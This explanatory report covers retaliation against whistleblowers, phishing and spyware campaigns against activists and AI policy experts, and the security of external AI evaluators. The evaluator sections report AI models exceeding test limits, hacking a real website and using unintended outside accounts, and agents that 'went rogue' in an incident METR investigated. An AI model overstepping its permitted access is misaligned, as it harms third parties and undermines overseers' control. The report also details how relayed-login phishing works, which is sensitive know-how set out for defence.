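Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblower cases and found that 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation and 13% received death threats. None of the cases involved AI whistleblowers; they came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, and the paper uses them to draw lessons for a future AI whistleblower office. The four people who received death threats had reported on an aircraft-engine maker, a nuclear services company, a Swiss bank, and, in one case, both the United Nations and the Sudanese government. AI in Arabia's *The Unheard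 Alarms of AI Whistleblowers* wrongly attributes both figures to "AI whistleblowers across 30 case studies."

They sampled from lists on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases, reading interviews and press reports. The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it omits those whose warnings had no effect and those who saw wrongdoing and said nothing.

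The paper records several forms of retaliation without giving a single definition of the term. The most common were harassment (27 to 37%) and unjust dismissal (20 to 30%). The paper defines harassment as any action meant to cause psychological harm, from hostility at work up to, but not including, death threats. The category therefore includes both a manager's deliberate coldness and a campaign of abuse.

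The sample is also small. Four of the 30 randomly sampled whistleblowers received death threats, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%, even among notable whistleblowers. The study does support the more modest conclusion that retaliation has been common among well-known whistleblowers in many industries and has often stopped short of dismissal. It also cites a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

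### Why these figures are not rates

Nobody knows how often people who speak up at frontier AI companies face retaliation, because nobody knows how many have spoken up or how many of them suffered for it. Collections of cases mostly cover people whose stories became public, and punishment is a major reason stories become public.

Counting only publicly known cases can greatly overstate how often companies retaliate. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns and their companies punish 50 of them, or 5%. If 20 of those 50 go to the press and only ten of the other 950 become publicly known, a researcher will find 30 cases, 20 of which (67%) involve retaliation.

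Collections of retaliation cases also miss some of the worst ones. Some people who suffer retaliation sign settlements that forbid them to discuss it. Others never speak up because they expect punishment, so a company that frightened its entire staff into silence would have no retaliation cases to find. Companies could fill part of this gap by publishing how many internal reports they receive and how many end in a complaint of retaliation. AIWI has asked them to do this, and none were doing so when it launched its campaign in July 2025.

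Incident counts also depend on what the counter includes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded no new whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI since its summer report. AIWI's collection includes OpenAI's subpoenas from those months. The two are consistent because the subpoenas went to outside critics, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the company.

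### Physical danger

None of AIWI's 22 published summaries mentions a physical attack on a whistleblower. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since an assault on a well-known AI critic would probably make the news. It is much weaker evidence that threats and stalking are rare, because victims often keep them private. The best-documented violence in the field, the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home, targeted a chief executive.

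AI insiders' fear of physical harm often centres on the death of Suchir Balaji, a 26-year-old former OpenAI researcher. In October 2024 he told the New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. Police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November, and the city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents disputed the finding, commissioned a private autopsy and sued the city for records. In February 2025 the medical examiner released the full autopsy report. The examiner's office and the police told the family's lawyers that investigators had found the apartment bolted from the inside and that the evidence did not support a finding of homicide, but his parents did not accept this.

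Balaji's public complaint was about copyright, and the official finding does not support counting his death as an attack on a whistleblower. ABC Money's *The AI Safety Expert Who Leaked OpenAI’s Darkest Internal Report* (2026) nevertheless presents his death as the extreme example in a pattern of safety researchers leaving AI companies.

The most alarming first-person account is *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide to coping with retaliation by AI labs, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The author says that the leader of a frontier lab made a veiled threat that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. The author reports then noticing attempts to compromise their digital and physical security and calling the police, who involved another agency. Large law firms turned the author away, supposedly because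 a senior executive had consulted each of them first to create a conflict of interest.

The account is unverified. The author names neither the company nor the executive, publishes no documents, and describes the security incidents in too little detail for others to assess. The reported threat depends on how the author understood an ambiguous remark. Large law firms often have conflicts because they already work for technology companies, although the author says one firm traced its conflict to a call from the lab's executive. The author was also raising money for their own security and for a new support group. The guide also casts doubt on the finding in Balaji's case but offers no evidence against it. Someone in real danger might have good reasons to leave out names and details, so these gaps don't show that the story is false.

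The guide argues that waiting for proof of a threat can be dangerous and that "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". Acting without proof makes sense when a precaution takes little effort, such as telling friends where one is going. But the saying is only partly right, because when an attack would normally leave traces, finding none makes an attack less likely. This matters for expensive precautions such as bodyguards, which the guide puts at the low thousands of dollars per day, enough to use up most people's savings within weeks. For most insiders, the public evidence gives a much stronger reason to spend that money on a lawyer.

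## Recorded hacking and surveillance of AI experts, activists and corporate critics

Some attacks on activists, journalists and critics have left stronger evidence than the victim's account, such as deceptive emails, malicious software or a guilty plea. Human rights groups have the longest record of being targeted in this way. Attacks on AI experts are much less documented, and the best-documented cases date from 2024 onwards.

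### Ten groups over four years

One of the first documented cases was GhostNet, a spying operation that targeted the Dalai Lama's office in India in 2008, according to Digital Rights Community's *What is a Targeted Attack?* Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed GhostNet and then enrolled ten civil society groups in a four-year study, "Communities @ Risk", to learn how common such attacks were. It summarised the study in *Civil Society Organizations Face Onslaught of Persistent Computer Espionage Attacks* (2014). Five of the groups worked on Tibet, three on China and two on human rights in many countries. Eight had 20 employees or fewer.

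Staff at the groups forwarded suspicious emails to Citizen Lab, whose researchers analyzed the attachments manually. The researchers also monitored network traffic at some groups. They visited and interviewed nine of the ten groups, as they describe in the chapter *Civil Society Perspectives and Responses*.

The groups submitted just over 800 emails. *Targeted Threat Index*, a technical paper from the study by Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, examined 3,617 files from these emails and found that 78% were malicious. Most of the malware was simple, but the attackers had put effort into the messages. About 97% of the emails to Tibetan groups mentioned a relevant regional issue, and 52% appeared to come from real organisations. In one email to a China group, the sender posed as the group's funder and mentioned a meeting that the group and the funder had planned but not announced.

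Another case began in December 2012, when a security expert in the Tibetan community emailed two Android apps to a member of the Tibetan parliament in exile. Six weeks later, a prominent Tibetan political figure received an email with the same wording that appeared to come from the same expert, but its apps had been altered to copy contacts, call history and text messages. The researchers later confirmed that someone had broken into the first recipient's email account, so the fake was almost impossible to recognise.

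Many AI safety nonprofits are as small as these groups and share a few funders, so a fake message about a grant would be an obvious way to attack them. Fake messages also do damage when nobody opens them, because Citizen Lab found that constant impersonation eroded trust within the communities and made people reluctant to use the tools they depended on.

The study doesn't show how often attacks occur or succeed. It relied on people noticing suspicious emails, so it probably missed the most convincing fakes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a recipient's colleague had opened the same email. One Tibetan group submitted 365 emails while two other groups submitted two each, but part of that gap reflects how diligently people forwarded them.

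### Scoring a message

To decide which emails to worry about, the researchers used a score that Hardy (2013) proposed in *Targeted Threat Index* for emails that deliver malware. The score multiplies two numbers. The first, from 0 to 5, measures how well the message is tailored to its recipient, and the second, from 1 to 2, measures how well the malware hides itself.

| Tailoring score | Meaning |
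|---|---|
| 0 | Not aimed at this recipient, such as ordinary spam |
| 1 | Aimed at the recipient, but the content is irrelevant or obviously false |
| 2 | Relevant content with questionable features, such as poor spelling |
| 3 | Relevant content that the recipient can partly verify, in the name of a real person or organisation |
| 4 | As for 3, and personalised, for example by addressing the recipient by name |
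| 5 | As for 4, and refers to confidential information |

| Technical multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The malware makes no attempt to hide its code |
| 1.25 | One simple protection |
| 1.5 | Several simple protections |
| 1.75 | Simple protections and an advanced one |
| 2 | Several advanced protections, clearly the work of professional engineers |

The highest possible score is 5 × 2 = 10. The altered Android apps came with a message based on a stolen private email, which scores 5 for tailoring. The malware had one simple protection, which scores 1.25, so the total is 5 × 1.25 = 6.25. Another email in the study reused a private message about a South African group's visit. Citizen Lab's *Cluster Analysis* gives that email a total of 6.75, but its component scores are also 5 and 1.25, so the total should be 6.25.

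By comparison, Hardy and colleagues gave a score of 4.0 to an attack on Bahraini activists that used FinFisher, an expensive commercial spying program. The malware earned the maximum multiplier of 2, but the clumsy email earned only 2 for tailoring. The index ranks the cheap malware higher because malware sent as an attachment can't do anything until someone opens it.

The scores depend on the judgement of five people, who rated the emails using a shared codebook. Two of the researchers then checked the tailoring scores. The multiplier measures only the malware's ability to hide, not the quality of the software flaw it exploits. The index also leaves out the consequences of a successful attack, so a threat model has to add them. An email that scores 2 but reaches the one person who knows a whistleblower's name may matter more than one that scores 6.

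### Later campaigns against activists and reporters

Ten years after the study, TibCERT, a security team that serves the Tibetan community, reviewed more than two decades of public data in *Cyber Espionage Against Tibetans* (2024). It reached the same conclusion about attacks on Tibetans, which usually combine basic technology with advanced deception.

In the Citizen Lab report *Tall Tales*, Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026) describe two groups that they believe worked for the Chinese government. Since April 2025, one of them has sent fake security alerts and messages under familiar names to Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists, and to journalists who cover them. It steals email passwords through fake login pages. Some of its targets had only a slight connection to the activists.

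Since June 2025 the second group has targeted journalists who report on China's treatment of critics abroad. It poses as a source with a promising story and asks the journalist to give an outside app access to their email account. The journalist signs in on the genuine login page and approves the request, so the attackers never need a password. A second login step does not stop this, and the app keeps its access even after the journalist changes the password. Journalists can protect themselves by refusing the request and occasionally checking the connected apps in their account settings.

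Attackers also pose as journalists. ICIJ, an international network of investigative reporters, found that someone had impersonated one of its Taiwanese partners as part of a wider operation against the network. The operation followed ICIJ's 2025 investigation of Beijing's pressure on critics abroad. Researchers and whistleblowers at AI companies could be targeted the same way, since reporters they have never met often contact them. Calling the newsroom on a number from its website would expose most impostors.

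Chinese state agencies buy much of this work from private contractors. Documents leaked from one of them, I-Soon, list prices of about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and $15,000 for access to a traffic police website. The email account of a four-person nonprofit would presumably cost much less. Brown and colleagues point out that low prices make it affordable to pursue people of minor interest. They also think the first group may be a contractor with several unrelated clients, because the security company Proofpoint also saw it attack Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

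In May 2025, someone posing as a US State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, to create special passwords for his email accounts and share them. According to Citizen Lab, these passwords bypassed his second login step. Google blocked the attack and attributed it to a Russian state-backed group. Giles studies intelligence and warfare, so his case suggests that expertise alone offers little protection against a patient impostor.

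### Mercenary spyware

Mercenary spyware is commercial phone-hacking software that companies sell mainly to governments. Once on a phone, it can read messages before the phone encrypts them, and some products can switch on the microphone. In 2012, Citizen Lab documented its use against activists. The best-known product, Pegasus, comes from the Israeli company NSO Group. Saudi Arabia used it against the iPhone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident living in Canada.

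The early attacks needed the victim to open a file or tap a link, which is why the index gives so much weight to the message. Some later attacks need no action from the victim. In June 2025 Citizen Lab confirmed that Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon, had infected the iPhones of the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino and another European journalist through iMessage. Against such attacks, the tailoring score is irrelevant and reading emails carefully is no defence. Prompt software updates help, as does Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that turns off features these attacks exploit.

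Attackers still use older methods. In February 2026 Amnesty International reported that Predator, spyware sold by the Intellexa group of companies, had infected the phone of the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido in 2024 after he opened a link sent over WhatsApp.

Technology companies now warn people whom they believe spyware customers have targeted:

- WhatsApp notified about 90 journalists and members of civil society in January 2025 that Graphite had targeted them.
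- Google said in December 2025 that it was warning several hundred accounts that Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023.
- Apple has sent warnings to users in more than 150 countries since 2021, but does not publish the number of people.

The warnings go to people an attacker targeted, and many of those attacks may have failed. Forensic confirmations are rarer but more reliable, because an expert has found traces of the attack on a particular phone. Those traces can disappear, so a phone without them may still have been hacked.

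Spyware companies say governments need their products against terrorists and serious criminals, and some targets are surely dangerous and hard to reach any other way. Paragon has presented itself as a supplier to democracies, but democracies differ over who counts as a legitimate target. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the country's intelligence services had lawfully used Paragon's Graphite spyware on two activists from a group that rescues migrants at sea. In 2025 the US immigration agency, ICE, revived a $2 million contract with Paragon.

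No forensic laboratory appears to have published a confirmed spyware infection of an AI safety researcher by early December 2026. This is somewhat reassuring because these laboratories are eager to publish new kinds of victim, but few AI researchers seem to have asked one to examine their phones. Most confirmed victims were found because a company warned them or because they already suspected a government and knew whom to call. A researcher who receives a warning from Apple, Google or WhatsApp should treat it as real, but should open the account directly instead of following a link in the message, because attackers imitate these warnings.

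### Hired hackers and a company's own security team

Companies and private clients have also targeted critics. In June 2020 Citizen Lab described Dark Basin, a hack-for-hire group that had targeted thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. Citizen Lab linked it with high confidence to BellTroX, a small company in India.

American nonprofits were among Dark Basin's main targets. Several belonged to the #ExxonKnew campaign, which accuses ExxonMobil of hiding what it knew about climate change. Others campaigned for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The hackers sent emails that imitated colleagues, lawyers and news alerts. In at least one case they used a stolen internal email as bait, so Citizen Lab concluded that they had already broken into someone's account.

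Citizen Lab could count the targets because the hackers made the mistake of sending victims to fake login pages through a link-shortening service that numbered its links in order. The researchers worked through the numbers and recovered almost 28,000 further links containing targets' email addresses. The list included people who had never noticed the emails, so it is a much better guide to who was at risk than anything that depends on victims coming forward.

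Citizen Lab found no strong evidence of who ordered the attacks on the climate groups. US prosecutors later charged Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator who had hired hackers in India and whose targets included climate activists. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison. Clients had paid him more than $4.8 million. Prosecutors said stolen documents reached the press and ExxonMobil cited the resulting articles in court. ExxonMobil denied knowing about the hacking or being involved in it, and Azari did not publicly name his clients.

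Intermediaries help a client deny involvement in hacking. A company can hire a law firm or consultancy, which hires an investigator, who hires hackers abroad, and each can say it did not know what the next one did. The client's denial may be true, because an investigator can hire hackers without telling the client. A theft that benefits a company therefore does not prove that the company paid for it. An AI nonprofit that finds its emails in a newspaper or court filing should keep the original messages and login records, which might later help identify the hacker.

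In August 2019 members of eBay's own security team directly harassed Ina and David Steiner, a couple in Natick, Massachusetts, whose newsletter about online selling had annoyed eBay's executives. They sent the couple live cockroaches and spiders, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. They also posted advertisements inviting strangers to the couple's home. Some of the team flew from California to follow the couple and planned to attach a tracking device to their car.

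The team planned to have eBay's own staff offer the Steiners help against the anonymous harassment. But the Steiners noticed a car following them, and local police traced it to the team. All seven people involved pleaded guilty. James Baugh, who ran the team, received 57 months in prison in 2022, and eBay agreed in 2024 to pay a $3 million criminal penalty.

eBay had dismissed the people involved after its own investigation, and prosecutors did not charge its former chief executive. Even so, the case is unusually strong evidence, because the participants admitted the facts in court. The harassment used no sophisticated technology, and nobody would have predicted it from the newsletter's modest size. It suggests that a critic's threat model should include a company's security staff exceeding their instructions, even if that is rare. No comparable conduct by an AI company has come to light.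 Critics who receive threats should report them to the police before accepting help from the company they write about.

### SweetSpecter and OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 a handful of people received an email from someone who claimed to have trouble with an AI tool and asked them to answer some questions or forward them to the "technical personnel". The email had a compressed file attached, named "some problems". Proofpoint, which called the attackers UNK_SweetSpecter, reported in its *Security Brief* that the file would install SugarGh0st, a program that records keystrokes and lets an attacker control the computer. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old tool that also appeared in Citizen Lab's study.

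Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation, which it didn't name. Five months later, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) identified the organisation as OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the sender had posed as a ChatGPT user seeking support and had written to employees at their work and personal addresses. Anyone who opened the attached file would have seen a list of plausible ChatGPT error messages while the malware installed in the background.

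OpenAI said its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. Its account leaves out what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which company filters do not normally cover. Almost all the addresses in the group's campaigns appeared to be public. Employees can protect their personal accounts as strongly as their work accounts and keep their personal addresses off public web pages.

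The evidence that China was responsible is fairly weak. Proofpoint relied mainly on Chinese-language traces in the malware and said it had nothing to strengthen that attribution. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based" because of information from a source it considered credible. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) noted that several Chinese groups had used Gh0st RAT, but its source code is public, so anyone could have adapted it. Proofpoint also pointed to the timing, as it first saw the file on 8 May, the day Reuters reported that the US government wanted to limit China's access to AI. The attackers could have built and sent the malware in response to that morning's news, but they more likely planned the attack earlier.

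The published accounts do not give the employees' jobs, so there is no sign that the attackers were targeting safety researchers in particular. Their request to forward the questions to technical staff suggests they were interested in how the product worked.

Because the attackers had ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI could also see what they asked the chatbot, which an email company could not. They asked for variations on a job recruitment message, themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that filters would not block. OpenAI judged in 2024 that its models had given them nothing they could not have found elsewhere, but the models available now write far more convincing messages.

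### TA415, TA419 and the AI policy experts

In July 2025 a Chinese group that Proofpoint calls TA415 posed as the US-China Business Council and invited specialists in trade and US–China relations to a closed-door briefing. That month and in August it also posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional committee on competition with China. Its targets worked in government, think tanks and universities. They specialized in trade rather than AI, but a similar fake invitation soon reached people working on AI policy.

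In February 2026, a group called TA419 impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* gives the subject line as "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Anthropic's models was in dispute at the time, so an analyst in the field might well have expected to hear from the company. TA419 had been trying to steal passwords from people at American and Japanese think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors since at least April 2025.

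From 8 July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and then Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls. The initial emails contained no links or attachments, and only people who replied received a link.

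Reuters identified one of the targets, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He told the agency that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he checked with others in the field before deciding it was fake. The Straits Times carried the Reuters story as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*. Parker said Engler was one of two people she knew had received such messages in her name.

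Proofpoint told Reuters that the campaign had fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. The targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, which suggested to Proofpoint that the hackers were interested in policymaking as well as technology. The headline of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, refers to AI firms, but the people described in the article worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, so they count as outside critics and advisers in a threat model.

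Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributed the campaigns to a group aligned with China. According to The Straits Times, Proofpoint based this on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, because several governments would like to read the email of American AI policy experts. The links to the group's infrastructure and earlier victims are more persuasive. China has long denied cyberespionage, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters.

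### How a relayed login works

TA419's links led to a page that looked like a shared folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Clicking a document opened what appeared to be a Microsoft login window. The method is called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, and it works in four steps:

1. The victim types a password into the fake window, and the attacker's server immediately passes it to Microsoft.
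2. Microsoft asks for a second proof of identity, such as a six-digit code, and the fake window shows the same request.
3. The victim enters the code, which the server passes on before it expires.
4. Microsoft accepts the login and returns a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. The attacker keeps it.

The attacker can then open the account without the password or another code. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* adds that TA419's software automatically ticked the "Keep me signed in" box to make the stolen session last longer.

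Checking the web address is little help against this attack, because TA419 drew the whole login window, including its frame and the address in it, inside the web page. On a computer, dragging the window towards the edge of the page can expose the fake, because a drawn window can't leave the page. A passkey is a stronger defence because it works only with the genuine site's address. Someone who has already entered a code should change the password and sign out of every session, since a new password may not end the attacker's session.

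Hardy and colleagues predicted something like this in 2014. They had advised groups to share documents through cloud services instead of email attachments, which would have stopped more than 95% of the malware two Tibetan groups received by email, but they warned that attackers might respond by targeting the cloud services. Sharing through the cloud is still better than opening attachments, but an invitation to a shared folder now deserves the same suspicion as an attached file.

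### The AI campaigns on the index

The Targeted Threat Index allows a rough comparison of these messages with the older ones. The scores below are judgements based on public descriptions of the emails, and another scorer could easily give a tailoring score one point higher or lower.

| Message | Tailoring | Technical multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, May 2024 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |
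| TA419 as an Anthropic employee, February 2026 | 4 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4.0 |
| TA419 as Lynne Parker, July 2026 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3.0 |

SweetSpecter's email was relevant to people who work on ChatGPT, but it came from an invented user with a free email account and had an oddly named attachment, so it scores a 2. Some scorers might give it a 3 because the decoy document contained realistic error messages. The malware arrived encrypted and was unpacked by several stages of code, which fits the description of multiple simple protections and gives a multiplier of 1.5. Counting these as one protection would lower the multiplier to 1.25. The total could therefore range from 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

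In February, TA419 impersonated an employee of a real company and chose a subject to suit one analyst, which justifies a 4. The July invitation used a real person's name but seems to have offered several people the same fictitious committee, so it gets a 3. Neither message reportedly contained confidential information, which a 5 requires.

The technical multiplier does not really apply to TA419, because its emails delivered no malware that could hide. The lowest multiplier the index allows is 1. The fake page made visitors pass a check for automated traffic, which may have kept out security scanners. Counting that check as one simple protection would raise the February total to 4 × 1.25 = 5.0. Yet the relayed login may well be the more dangerous attack, since it defeats the login codes many people rely on and leaves nothing on the victim's computer for antivirus software to find. The July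 message and SweetSpecter's malware get the same total, which shows how poorly the index handles stolen logins. For stolen logins, it makes more sense to keep the tailoring score, drop the multiplier and ask whether the target's login method would have stopped the attack.

Hardy and colleagues treated the tailoring score as a sign of how much effort an attacker had spent on a particular victim. A language model can now write a personal, well-informed invitation in seconds, so a 4 no longer means that a person spent a day studying the target, though it still indicates how likely the message is to fool someone. A 5 is still informative about the attacker, because a model can't supply confidential details unless someone has already stolen them. If a message mentions an unannounced meeting, the recipient should therefore warn everyone else who knew about it.

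### Why the record is uneven

Security companies mostly see attacks on their own customers. Proofpoint filters email for paying organisations, so its research can include attacks on a think tank with a contract, but usually not on a freelance critic with a free email account. Google and Microsoft see far more accounts but publish only a selection of cases. An absence of reports about small AI nonprofits is therefore partly due to a lack of monitoring.

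Reports can also arrive late. Infosecurity Magazine describes Proofpoint's publication of 1 October 2026 as the first public report on TA419, almost 18 months after the group's earliest known activity. Attackers had been using Anthropic's name as bait since February. Proofpoint may have needed the time to confirm its conclusions, and publishing early can teach attackers what to change. But an analyst who received a similar email in June would have found no public warning about the group. Small organisations can shorten the delay by telling each other about suspicious messages straight away, as Engler did when he asked around.

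Failed attacks are easier to record than successful ones. OpenAI's filters caught SweetSpecter's emails, and Engler noticed that something was wrong. Public reports on TA419 identify nobody who lost an account, but victims might not know that the attackers had copied their session, or might prefer not to say. Successful attacks tend to become public when an organisation calls in outside investigators. Greig describes one such case, in which the security company Cisco Talos investigated an attack on Taiwanese academics, think tanks and civil society groups in March 2026 and went on to find about 350 compromised devices in eight Asian countries.

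Chinese operations also dominate the record. They are extensive, but much of the research starts with groups that work on Tibet or China, and most of the companies that publish it are American and have less reason to expose operations by the United States or its allies. A government can also get a lot of information from its own citizens by court order instead of phishing. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* quotes Proofpoint's prediction that TA419 will continue to impersonate real experts, which seems likely. But a researcher who prepares only for Chinese phishing may be unprepared for the adversary most interested in them, which may not be the best documented one.

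## The security of external evaluators with access to AI companies

An external evaluator has to see some of a company's secrets to check the company's claims, so a spy could steal those secrets from the evaluator. The evaluator also collects findings that the company may want to soften or delay. The evaluator's threat model therefore has to include both spies and the company, which usually runs the protections against spies.

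### What each form of access exposes

Evaluators can test a model through the interface customers use, through an extended interface the developer opens for them, or from inside the company's systems.

| Form of access | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can lose | What the evaluator can be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model's answers | The account, unpublished findings | Breaking the terms of service, publishing a way past the safeguards |
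| Extended interface | Unreleased models, versions with weaker safeguards, some internal data | Login credentials, test records, the company's release plans | A leak about an unreleased model, damage the model does during a test |
| Work inside the company | Source code, training data, records of models' reasoning, staff | Employees' confidences, control over its own notes | Any later leak, taking secrets to a rival |

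An evaluator who tests a model through its public interface needs nobody's permission and holds little that a spy could not get by opening an account. The evaluator is mainly exposed to the company, which can see the prompts and close the account. The findings still need protection, because criminals could use a working method for getting past a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the flaw.

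An extended interface may show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, or let evaluators fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. Developers sometimes switch off safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model can do without them. The evaluators then have to contain a more dangerous model than the one the public uses.

OpenAI (2026) describes two cases from that summer in which a tester failed to keep models within the intended limits of a test. Irregular ran hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a set-up mistake left them connected. The invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had allowed internet access on purpose, and models from OpenAI and another developer used outside accounts and services that the institute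 had not meant them to touch. The institute said one possible cause was that it had not told the models how they could use the connection. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it approves such tests, and how testers isolate models, handle credentials and report incidents.

Working inside a company does not give an evaluator more access in every respect. METR's researchers read internal records on OpenAI's premises in the summer of 2026, but they could not run the main model they were investigating. Evaluators who have worked inside a company are also obvious suspects when something leaks. OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the premises in August, of leaking the Astra story, which he denies.

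### The RUSI study

In a May 2026 report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues studied the security of evaluators' access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff from AI companies. They drew on 39 experts in all, and asked participants and other specialists to review drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project and has an interest in the outcome, though the researchers argue for both meaningful access and tighter security. The report covers closed models and excludes government testing.

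The report sorts the risks into seven categories:

- theft of a working copy of the model;
- reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the company built it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- theft of an evaluator's credentials;
- access that stays open after the work has ended.

A matrix then shows how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards and lingering access. Permission to read the internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure.

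Evaluation results are among the least risky types overall, but they rate high for accidental exposure. That rating matters particularly to evaluators because the results may sit on their own computers. A list of the safeguards that failed would help an attacker even if it contained none of the developer's code.

Hurel and colleagues found mostly ordinary weaknesses. Companies decide on access case by case, security expectations vary, and there is no agreed definition of "adequate access". Evaluators may share credentials carelessly or keep accounts they no longer need. These two problems make every other risk worse, so their report treats managing credentials and closing old accounts as core protections for any evaluation.

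It recommends controls such as hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, screening of evaluators' staff and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a common vocabulary for levels of access, shared standards for granting and revoking access, and regular updates to the matrix as companies and evaluators share information about incidents.

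The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of its examples come from actual evaluations. Its table of controls has no entry for tampering, although the report rates the ability to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access in its matrix. A larger gap for evaluators is that all seven categories describe harm to the developer's model or secrets. None covers a developer that withdraws access after an unwelcome finding or uses an evaluator's records to identify an employee.

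### Why a spy might start with the evaluator

A small evaluator may hold valuable secrets but have no security department to guard them. If a developer can withstand a $1 million operation (the third of RAND's five security levels) but its evaluator cannot withstand a $10,000 one (the second level), a spy can steal secrets they both hold from the evaluator for a hundredth of the price.

The evaluator may also work for several rival companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For a report in May 2026, four of these companies contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. It is not public how much of this METR keeps on its own systems, but a break-in there could expose more than one company.

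Attackers already use suppliers in this way. In August 2025, thieves stole login tokens from an AI chatbot that the software company Salesloft supplied, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts without breaking into each customer separately. Hurel and colleagues also recount how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the complete model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The report classifies this as accidental exposure, though the upload was presumably deliberate.

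Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Publishing such details is good for accountability, but it also helps an attacker send a fake email about a new assessor account at a time when it would seem natural. Evaluators can agree with the developer beforehand on how genuine instructions will arrive, and check anything else by phone.

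Hurel and colleagues cite no case of a spy entering an AI company through an evaluator. Companies might keep such a case quiet, or spies may not have needed to try, since the companies' own employees know more. The risk depends heavily on what material the evaluator takes away. If the source code stays on the developer's premises, a spy who breaks into the evaluator's email will find drafts and correspondence but not the code. The evaluator's staff would still be worth approaching, because they remember what they saw.

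### The terms for METR and Redwood Research

Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August, for six days in total. The three took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

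The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI supplied data at their request, including more than a thousand full records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The day before it accepted these terms, METR had proposed that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI let METR run one of the two models, but not the one behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

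OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The two organizations worked out wording to mark the removals, and METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, complained that the investigation covered "only a small part" of what had happened. The company called the collaboration an important precedent. METR was also grateful and described OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and extra data. No law obliged OpenAI to let anyone in, and it twice extended the visit when the researchers found gaps.

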